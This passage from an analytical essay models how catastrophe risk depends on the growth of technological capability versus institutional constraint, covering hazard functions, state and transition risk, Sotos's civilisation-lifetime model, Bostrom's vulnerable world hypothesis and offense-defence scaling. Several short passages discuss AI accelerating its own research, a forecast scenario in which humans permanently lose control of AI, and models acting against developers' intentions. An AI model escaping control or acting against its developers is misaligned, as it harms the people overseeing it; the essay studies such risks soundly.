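Growth could also be faster than exponential if each advance raised the proportional growth rate, as it would if AI sped up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) addressed this possibility. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that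 METR found most informative.

One doubling of the growth rate does not show that more will follow. In the table's example of growth to infinity, the rate doubles after ten years, again after five more, and again after two and a half. A single step up followed by steady growth looks the same at first. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The loop has to be strong enough to keep accelerating even when the supply of computing power is fixed. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strictest limits from scarce computing power, but that such limits could still slow progress later, and he calls an explosion of this kind "far from inevitable". Even if the loop is strong enough, the curve can describe only the years before something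 runs short, because no physical quantity becomes infinite.

### Constraint that moves in jumps

Institutions probably don't change at the slow, steady pace usually assumed, either. In the 1990s, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used case studies of issues such as nuclear energy and pesticides to develop a theory of "punctuated equilibrium". They argued that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) attributed this pattern to the way governments handle information, giving most problems too little attention and a few urgent ones a great deal.

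*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares the way governments respond to worsening problems to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and then they slip all at once. In government, the friction comes from rules that make action difficult, such as the need for several bodies to agree. A worsening problem gets little response until it passes some threshold, after which officials rush to make up for the delay. The threshold varies because a war or an economic crisis can draw attention away from a problem that would have received it in a quieter year.

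To test the idea, Jones and Baumgartner pooled 50 years of United States federal budget data in some 60 spending categories and calculated the yearly percentage change in each, as *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* recounts. If governments adjusted in proportion to thousands of unrelated problems, the changes should form a bell curve. The actual distribution has a tall peak of tiny changes, few moderate ones and far more huge ones than a bell curve would have. Denmark's 1986 budget is an example. Breunig (2006) found a median change of 1.4% across programmes, but a cut of more than 20% for energy and environment and a 13% rise for foreign affairs and justice.

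The standard statistic for such a shape is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues report 66 for American budget authority and 21 for statutes. Because a few extreme values can inflate kurtosis, they prefer L-kurtosis, a steadier version that is about 0.12 for a bell curve. American budget authority has an L-kurtosis of 0.48 and Danish central government spending 0.43, but American statutes have only 0.25, the same as presidential election results. The evidence for long pauses and sudden jumps is therefore strong for budgets and more modest for laws. Because this evidence covers every area of policy, it does not show that technological disasters cause the jumps, or that the jumps are big enough to close a gap.

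If constraint does move this way, the trigger matters as much as the size of the leap. In the example where capability doubles every year, suppose each leap brings institutions level with capability. If they leap whenever the ratio reaches 32, they need to do so every five years indefinitely. Leaping whenever the difference reaches 100 units stops it from ever exceeding 100, but the leaps have to come faster and faster. The first comes after nearly seven years, the second a year later, and by year 10 institutions must leap every seven weeks.

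## How a gap turns into danger

Growth curves describe only capability and constraint. To get from them to a chance of catastrophe, the argument needs a hazard function, which gives the hazard rate for every combination of the two. One of the simplest is

h = c × C^a / K^b,

where c is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponents a and b are elasticities. When capability rises by 1%, the hazard rate rises by about a%, and when constraint rises by 1%, it falls by about b%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a function of the same shape, in which society gives up some consumption for safety.

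Taking logarithms gives

ln h = ln c + a ln C − b ln K.

It follows that the hazard grows at the rate

a × g − b × k.

The hazard therefore rises when a × g is greater than b × k. The usual argument is just that g is greater than k, which is the same condition only if a equals b.

If capability grows 20% a year and constraint 5%, with a = 1 and b = 5, the hazard falls 5% a year (1 × 20 − 5 × 5 = −5). An elasticity of 5 would make sense if a catastrophe required five independent safeguards to fail at once, and each became 5% less likely to fail every year. After 50 years, the ratio of capability to constraint has grown 1,800-fold, but the hazard has fallen to a twelfth of its initial level. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, it adds up to 0.02 over all time, so the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 98%.

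Now suppose capability grows 5% a year and constraint 6%, with a = 2 and b = 1. The hazard rises 4% a year, even though constraint grows faster than capability. For example, capability could be the number of laboratories handling deadly viruses, and constraint the number of inspections. If a laboratory's chance of an accident is inversely proportional to how often inspectors visit it, each laboratory becomes 1% safer every year. But the number of laboratories grows 5% a year, so the total risk still rises 4%. If the total risk starts at 0.1% a year, an accident is more likely than not within 84 years.

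So faster growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger to grow. The comparison of growth rates also depends on the units. If a missile's range grows 5% a year, the area within its range grows 10%. Measuring area instead of range therefore doubles g without changing the missile, but it also halves the elasticity a, so a × g stays the same.

If a equals b and constraint grows as fast as capability, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Even if constraint grows faster than capability, it may not help much. For example, if a and b are both 1, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, and constraint outgrows capability by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, the hazard adds up to 1 over all time and the chance of surviving for ever is 37%.

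### A falling hazard that still adds up

When growth is slower than exponential, constraint can outgrow capability for ever and still fail to make survival possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which capability is (1 + t)^p after t years and constraint is (1 + t)^2. If the hazard is proportional to their ratio, it is proportional to

(1 + t)^p × (1 + t)^(−2) = (1 + t)^(p − 2).

Constraint outgrows capability whenever p is below 2. But the total hazard over time is finite only if the hazard falls faster than 1/t, which requires p below 1. The table shows the results for a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year.

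| p | Which grows faster | Cumulative hazard | Chance of surviving for ever | Years until catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Constraint | 0.002 | 99.8% | Never |
| 1 | Constraint | Infinite | 0 | About 10^301 |
| 1.5 | Constraint | Infinite | 0 | 121,000 |
| 2 | Neither | Infinite | 0 | 693 |
| 3 | Capability | Infinite | 0 | 36 |

For p from 1 up to 2, constraint's lead grows every year, yet catastrophe is still certain. At p = 1, the expected catastrophe is so distant that no physical process could be relied on to last until then, while at p = 3 it falls within a working lifetime.

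### Other links between the gap and the hazard

The hazard does not have to depend on a ratio. In the earlier example, capability starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, while constraint starts at 10 and grows 3%, so constraint catches up after 230 years. The table applies four hazard functions to these two curves, using invented numbers.

| Hazard rate | What happens to it | Chance of surviving for ever |
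|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the ratio | Falls from 0.1% by 1% a year | 90% |
| Proportional to the difference | Rises from 0.1% to 1.6% in year 190, then falls to zero by year 230 | 17% |
| Proportional to the difference, with a ceiling of 0.5% | Reaches the ceiling in year 89 and stays there for 136 years | 40% |
| Zero unless the difference exceeds 1,000, and 1% when it does | Appears in year 142 and disappears in year 216 | 48% |

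Two people could agree about every past and future value of capability and constraint, and one could expect survival while the other expected disaster.

A ratio of capability to constraint makes sense if capability multiplies the number of dangerous attempts and constraint divides the share that succeed. A difference makes sense if safeguards protect some things completely and others not at all. If there are 500 dangerous laboratories and enough inspectors to make 400 of them safe, the danger comes from the other 100. Using a difference requires measuring capability and constraint in the same unit, and it implies that danger disappears once the safeguards cover everything.

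A threshold model suits a system that absorbs strain up to some limit. A flood wall keeps out every flood lower than the wall. An outbreak of disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and can become an epidemic if each infects more. Below the threshold, a widening gap does no harm, so a long safe record is weak evidence of how close the threshold is. The gap may also never reach the threshold. If capability and constraint both grow linearly and their ratio levels off at 2, it will never reach a threshold of 3.

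A ceiling on risk is plausible where extra capability stops adding danger. Once two countries can destroy each other, doubling their arsenals does not double the yearly chance of war. That chance cannot exceed the chance of a crisis in which somebody might start one. But even a low ceiling can be too high to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a realistically risk-averse planner who discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would refuse AI that raised economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year if the extinction hazard leveled off above about 0.009% a year.

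The same paper's logarithmic hazard would fit a world in which every tenfold increase in power added one more kind of catastrophe, each with the same yearly chance. In the simplest version of this hazard, humanity's expected lifespan is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected lifespan. This effect is much milder than with the exponential curves.

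Constraint can also reduce the hazard faster than a power law would. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models AI safety research as a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so each addition of a given size removes the same percentage of the remaining hazard. This assumption would be reasonable if every new safeguard caught the same share of the accidents that got past all the others, but not if the safeguards shared a weakness.

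With this link, the hazard can fall even when capability grows exponentially and constraint grows only linearly. Suppose the hazard is proportional to capability, which grows 5% a year, and society adds 0.06 to S every year. The hazard then falls 1% a year forever, even though the proportional growth rate of S falls towards zero. In this case, the world would become steadily safer under Malthus's pair of curves, although the gap between them widens on every measure.

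### State risk and transition risk

So far the hazard has depended on the levels of capability and constraint, but some dangers depend on change. A state risk lasts as long as a society stays in a given condition, while a transition risk comes from moving to a new one. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk". According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, the name "transition risk" comes from Ord's *The Precipice*.

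Asteroids are a state risk. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year for it to happen. A risky experiment is a transition risk, because the danger comes from doing it, whether this year or next.

EA Forum associates natural dangers with state risk and human-made dangers with transition risk, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions. The inference is weak, because human-made dangers can also persist. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous every year that countries keep them ready to fire. One technology can also carry both kinds of risk. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), every month that an AI model is in use brings new opportunities for people to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions,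 and training a stronger model is dangerous in itself.

### Why moving faster can reduce state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, for state risk, slowing technology down as a precaution can be a mistake. They assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that technology passes through a fixed sequence of levels. "Technology" here includes protective inventions such as vaccines, so the hazard can rise at some levels and fall at others.

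In this model, cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(C) dt.

Let v be the speed at which technology advances, dC/dt. A small advance dC takes dC/v years, so one can replace dt with dC/v and add up the hazard over levels of technology:

H = ∫ (h(C)/v) dC.

Each level's contribution to H is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Raising v shortens that time without changing the hazard at that level, so H falls if it was finite. If H was infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount, so catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make H finite. For example, if the hazard is inversely proportional to C, survival is impossible when C grows as 1 + t but possible when it grows as (1 + t)².

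Suppose a society faces a 0.1% risk of destruction each year for 100 years, then 0.5% a year for another 100, before it reaches technology that makes it permanently safe. Its chance of getting there is 55%. At double speed it spends 50 years in each stage, and the chance rises to 74%. But the faster society enters the more dangerous stage sooner. Its chance of surviving the first century is 74%, compared with 90% for the slower society, which stays ahead until year 140. People who judged acceleration by its first century would conclude that it had greatly increased the risk.

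Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays constant and eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 state. The yearly danger might be much lower than today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century kept repeating, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

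The greater the existing state risk, the more there is to gain from moving quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year, or at most about 0.1% over a thousand years. If asteroids and volcanoes were the only state risks, there would be little reason to hurry, so the case for speed depends on dangers that people have already created.

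### What the acceleration result assumes

The result depends on reaching safety eventually. The simple model gives no reason why later technology should be safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, accelerating it means blindly hoping that the trend will reverse. They offer one possible reason in a separate model, where richer societies choose to buy more safety.

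If safety never comes, the total risk over time is infinite with or without acceleration, but acceleration can bring catastrophe much sooner. A society that stops at a hazard of 0.01% a year lasts 10,000 years on average, while one that quickly moves on to a permanent hazard of 1% a year lasts little more than a century.

More importantly, the derivation assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. It treats constraint as part of the technological sequence, so each level of capability comes with the same safeguards, however soon it arrives. This rules out the possibility that safeguards lag behind capability, which is what worries people who think technology outpaces institutions.

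Suppose a and b are both 1, capability grows 5% a year, constraint grows 6%, and the hazard starts at 0.1%. The hazard then falls 1% a year and adds up to 0.1 over time. Doubling both growth rates makes it fall 2% a year and halves the total to 0.05. But if capability's growth doubles to 10% and constraint's stays at 6%, the hazard rises 4% a year and long-run survival becomes impossible. Raising constraint's growth to 11%, slightly less than double, is enough to make the hazard fall 1% a year again and return the total to 0.1. If constraint grows any slower than that, the total is higher than it was before capability sped up.

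Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their (1 + t)^p example to make the same point. In it, constraint depends on time and not on technology, so raising p from below 1 to above 1 speeds up only capability and makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. Some real safeguards come from technology. For example, better sequencing machines help doctors detect new diseases. Others run on a fixed schedule, like the state legislatures in Ogburn's day that met every two years even as factories bought new machines.

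People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development. Because it changes the sequence, the result about moving along a fixed one does not apply.

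### When the speed itself is dangerous

For transition risk, suppose the hazard is proportional to v^z, where v is again the speed of technological advance and z measures how strongly the danger responds to it. The same substitution gives a cumulative hazard proportional to

∫ v^(z − 1) dC.

Doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^z but halves the number of years a given amount of progress takes. The total hazard over that progress falls by 29% if z is 0.5, stays the same if z is 1, and doubles if z is 2.

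An exponent of 1 fits experiments that each carry their own fixed risk. Ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster, leave about a 90% chance of survival, whether scientists do them in one year or ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this assumption in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, and Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn from an urn can be read the same way. An exponent above 1 would fit if doing more experiments at once made them interfere with one another or left fewer qualified people to check each one. The exponent could be below 1 if several inventions arriving together caused one period of upheaval instead of several.

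With pure transition risk, danger comes only from developing new technology, so a society that stops avoids all further risk. If z is 1, a society that only slows down faces the same total risk as it would at its original pace, because it still does every dangerous experiment eventually.

Most realistic cases combine both kinds of risk. Gan shows that when z is 1, the total risk splits into a state part, which grows with the time spent at each level, and a transition part, which does not depend on speed. Slowing down then raises the total risk unless it also has some other effect, such as giving constraint time to grow.

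If z is greater than 1, there is a safest speed. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition hazard is 0.4% × v² a year, where v is the speed in units of capability per year. Each unit of capability then adds 0.001/v + 0.004v to the cumulative hazard, which is 0.005 at a speed of 1, 0.004 at 0.5, and 0.0104 at 0.1. The minimum is at 0.5, where the two kinds of risk are equal. A lower state hazard would lower the safest speed, but the safest speed would be zero only if there were no state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this result generally in the revised version of their paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, and add in the abstract that the safest growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Their result does not show whether the world is now above or below that rate, because that depends on the size of each kind of risk and on z.

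People who accept the distinction can therefore still disagree about speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, explains that he thought the state risk of waiting for advanced AI was low compared with the transition risk of building it, so he was wary of fast progress in computer hardware.

### When constraint takes time to build

Slowing down has a clear benefit when people use the extra time to build constraint. Gan works out when a pause is worth its cost. Let m be the proportion by which a month's safety research reduces all later hazard, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly state hazard of standing still. A short pause reduces the cumulative hazard by about

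m × A − w

per month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only prolongs the exposure.

Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. At the start, A is 1.386, m is about 0.086 and w is 0.002, so each month of pause removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. By month 16, pausing adds to the hazard because the AI is already so dangerous that pausing is itself risky, and little of the transition remains for new knowledge to make safer.

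In this scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan assumed a productivity for safety research that would produce that figure. He notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

An early pause also loses some of its advantage if researchers learn more from stronger AI and their early lessons go out of date. When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to month 9. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully into use. He considers only people alive today, for whom ageing and disease are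 a state risk that will otherwise kill them, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

Building constraint need not slow capability. In his paper on the allocation of computing power, Gan lets the developer take computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from its work on stronger AI. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. These figures depend on the scenario's guesses, but the mechanism is general. A society can reduce danger by raising k while leaving g unchanged, as long as it can give up something other than progress.

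## How the spread of capability and the balance of attack and defence matter

The danger from a society's most advanced technology can grow even when the technology doesn't improve, because more people gain access to it. A nuclear arsenal can end a civilisation, but very few people can launch one. A cheap technique that any trained biologist could use might give thousands of people the same power. Some models of risk are therefore based on the number of people who can cause a disaster rather than on how advanced the technology is.

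Let E be the number of actors (people, groups or governments) who could cause a catastrophe, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Each actor gets through the year without causing it with probability 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so for y years is

S = (1 − P)^(Ey).

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so S is close to e^(−EPy). The cumulative hazard is then E × P × y, and the hazard rate is

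h = E × P.

P is the chance that an actor tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people have the means, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The hazard is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.1% a year. Constraint can lower any of the three numbers by restricting access, discouraging attempts or making them fail. If the number of capable people grows 10% a year and nothing else changes, the hazard doubles about every seven years, even without new inventions.

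### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) uses this formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. In this model, the first catastrophe ends the civilisation. E reflects the technology and how widely it has spread. P reflects psychology and society, and covers every reason an actor might set off the catastrophe, including hatred, folly, mental illness and accidents.

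If E and P stay constant, the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years. The mean is always slightly less than 1/(EP), because −ln(1 − P) is slightly larger than P. Other dangers, such as asteroids, would shorten both.

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median of 1,000 years then requires each leader to have at most a 0.035% chance per year of ending civilisation. To see how far biotechnology might raise E, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 articles with about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. The table applies his formula to the 180,000 figure and to two others he considers. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000, and that it could reach a million if hospitals everywhere employed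 people to engineer viruses as treatments.

| Yearly chance per person (P) | Median lifetime, E = 10,000 | Median lifetime, E = 180,000 | Median lifetime, E = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 69 years | 4 years | 8 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 693 years | 39 years | 7 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 6,900 years | 385 years | 69 years |
| 1 in a billion | 69,000 years | 3,900 years | 693 years |

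Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about P. He also offers the model as an explanation for why astronomers have found no other civilisations. After 80 median lifetimes, only about one civilisation in 10^24 would remain, and the visible universe has roughly 10^24 stars.

The PubMed count is a weak basis for E. It measures how many people might be able to use a civilisation-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms. To count towards E, a person must also be able to make or obtain the weapon and deliver it widely enough. Nobody has measured P either, and in the table a tenfold error in P changes the answer tenfold.

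### What the short lifetimes depend on

Assuming that E and P stay constant can make estimates of civilisation's survival too high or too low. By Sotos's formula, a median survival time of 600 years falls to just under 200 if E grows 1% a year. If defences gradually reduce E, civilisation may survive for ever. With 10,000 capable people (E) and P at 1 in 10 million, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. If E then halves every 50 years, the hazard adds up to 0.07 over all time, which leaves a 93% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

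Sotos allows for defence, since E counts only people whose attacks would get past existing defences. But keeping E constant means that defences never improve overall. He argues that this could happen if new methods of attack kept replacing those that people had learned to stop. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. Even a known remedy might come too late, because people would have to detect the attack, then test, manufacture and distribute the remedy before the disease spread. These are good reasons to expect defence to be hard, but the million-year example also requires that no defence works against more than one attack.

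Sotos calls his estimates of civilisation's lifetime a best case for a given average P, because he thinks any variation in P would shorten them. This is true if P differs from person to person, since one person determined to end civilisation is more dangerous than thousands who are each slightly inclined to. But uncertainty about a P that everyone shares has the opposite effect. Suppose E is 10,000 and P is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10 million. Using the average of 1 in 10 million gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. The true chance is 57%, because there is a 50% chance that P is zero and there is no danger.

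The assumption that the first attack ends civilisation also matters a great deal. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which each of ten billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That implies 1,000 attacks in the first year, so if the first attack ended civilisation, the median lifetime would be about six hours. In Cooper's model, humanity instead lasts 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people, probably because each attack also kills potential attackers. With about 290,000 people left, there would be an attack about every 35 years, the time a population growing 2% a year takes to double.

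### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a single discovery suddenly made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

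Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists did not know this before they investigated, so he considers humanity lucky.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

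- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

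| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What might help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Destruction is so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Policing that stops attacks beforehand |
| 2a | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global governance that makes every state limit the damage |
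| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Bad luck with a hidden danger | More caution beforehand |

Sotos's formula fits Type 1, where E is large. It can also describe Type 2a, where E may be only 2 but each state's P is high. It doesn't fit Type 2b, because no single actor can cause the disaster. Type 0 is a transition risk, since the danger comes from trying the technology for the first time.

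Sotos and Bostrom disagree about how much reducing the number of people who want destruction would help. In Sotos's model, halving P halves the hazard. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows whether a black-ball technology would require one attacker or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span three to six powers of ten, the chance is 5% to 10%. The estimates differ because Sotos calculates how soon the first attack will come, while Bostrom asks whether there will be enough attackers to cause devastation.

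### Objections to the hypothesis

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that there is none. The historical record can't settle the question, because if black balls are rare, people could easily have drawn many balls without finding a black one.

The urn also leaves out much of what people know about technology. Researchers often have some idea of what they will find, and one invention can protect against another. Bostrom accepts that differential technological development would make no sense if nobody could guess a ball's colour before drawing it. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours, and he allows for vulnerabilities that close when somebody invents a defence. How long the defence takes to arrive can matter as much as whether the black ball exists. If a discovery creates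 a 5% yearly chance of devastation, the total chance is 14% if a defence arrives after three years and 92% if it takes 50.

The most serious objections concern his remedies. For Type 1 vulnerabilities, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. He argues that states might need to build such a system in advance, because it would take years to set up and they might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery.

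Even very good surveillance might not be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people today. If all of them tried and police stopped 99.9%, eight would succeed. The world could survive this if each destroyed a city, but not if each could destroy civilisation. If the system also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would accept locking up innocent people at this rate after losing several great cities.

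Surveillance could also help a despotic government suppress all opposition, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. Harsh policing might radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of despotism and does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. His argument gives a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but someone could accept the hypothesis and still think these measures are more dangerous than the black ball.

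### How growth in capability can favour defence

The models so far treat improvements in defence as separate from growth in capability, but the same technology often helps both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides invest more, the growth in many conflicts first favours attack and later defence.

One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. An attacker wants to find flaws that the defender has missed, and the defender wants to find flaws in order to fix them. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, the defender makes enough to find D, and neither side's discoveries affect the other's. As long as A and D are no greater than N, the expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is

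A × (N − D)/N.

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the defender has an 80% chance of missing each flaw the attacker found, so the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the expected number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, because the defender has missed only two. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. The table also covers an attacker who always makes twice as much effort. Once the attacker has found all ten flaws, extra effort doesn't help.

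| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes equal effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort | Attacker's lead in effort when making twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last two columns, the attacker's lead keeps growing, but the number of usable flaws peaks at five and then falls to zero. If attackers' effort stands for capability and defenders' effort for constraint, the danger disappears even though the difference between the two keeps growing and their ratio stays at 2.

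The improvement comes much later if one flaw is enough for a disaster. When each side finds eight of the ten flaws at random, the attacker has a 98% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. When each finds nine, the chance is still 90%, and it reaches zero only when the defender finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. The defender must be able to stop an attack at any point that it fully covers, and enough investment must let it cover every point. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. Finally, the attack must do real damage if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it is stopped at every point. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border and a large enough one can defend all of it.

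Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because defensive missiles would get in one another's way before they could block every path to the target. Suppose each defensive missile has a 90% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and any missile that gets through hits. On average, one missile hits if both sides fire ten, and 100 hit if both fire 1,000, so growth on both sides favours the attacker at every scale.

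Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Sotos gives a reason to doubt that defenders could counter every possible variant of a virus. Influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ from the original by two letters of genetic code, and about 12 trillion that differ by three. Only a tiny fraction would work as distinct viruses, but that could still be too many to counter one by one. Defenders would have a better chance with measures that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaning indoor air.

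### Who gets new tools first

In the software example, defenders benefit most if they get powerful tools before attackers do. Companies that run their AI models on their own computers can monitor use and refuse dangerous requests. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they can't recall downloaded copies. Releasing an open-weight model can therefore raise E suddenly.

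According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months. The lag between open and closed models gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws with tools that attackers can't download, although some attackers may get access to closed models. This lag is separate from the lag of constraint behind capability.

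A case in October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of finding flaws before attackers do. Security researchers using AI reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and its maintainers released emergency fixes. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October monitors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws. Some had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack, but there had been no mass exploitation and no publicly known victim.

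We would expect this outcome if AI helped defenders first, but it is weak evidence that AI did. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reports that Amazon detected attempted attacks four days before the flaws became public, so attackers may have known about the flaws before fixes existed. It also quotes a security specialist's warning that victims often confirm break-ins only weeks or months later.

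The software example also assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but somebody still has to fix every affected computer. Information Age cites a count of more than five million internet addresses running PHP, many of them on old or neglected systems that may never receive the fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In another 2026 study, Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

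## When richer societies buy more safety

The argument for unlimited risk depends on the assumption that nothing closes the gap between capability and constraint, which economists have a reason to doubt. People who are already well off gain little from another rise in income, and they have more to lose by dying. If whole societies behave the same way, they will give up a larger share of their income for safety as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this idea in the separate model mentioned earlier, where constraint is a choice.

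### The choice between consumption and safety

In this model, technology determines the most a society could consume in a year. The society can consume all of it or give up a share to reduce the danger. That share includes spending on protection, such as pandemic detection systems, and output lost because governments ban risky production methods.

Capability, C, is potential consumption. Constraint, K, is potential consumption divided by actual consumption, so K is 1 if society gives up nothing, 2 if it gives up half and 10 if it gives up nine-tenths. It follows that

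consumption = C / K.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write A for C, and x for 1/K, the share that society consumes. With their α and β as the elasticities a and b, their hazard rate is the power law used earlier:

h = c × C^a / K^b.

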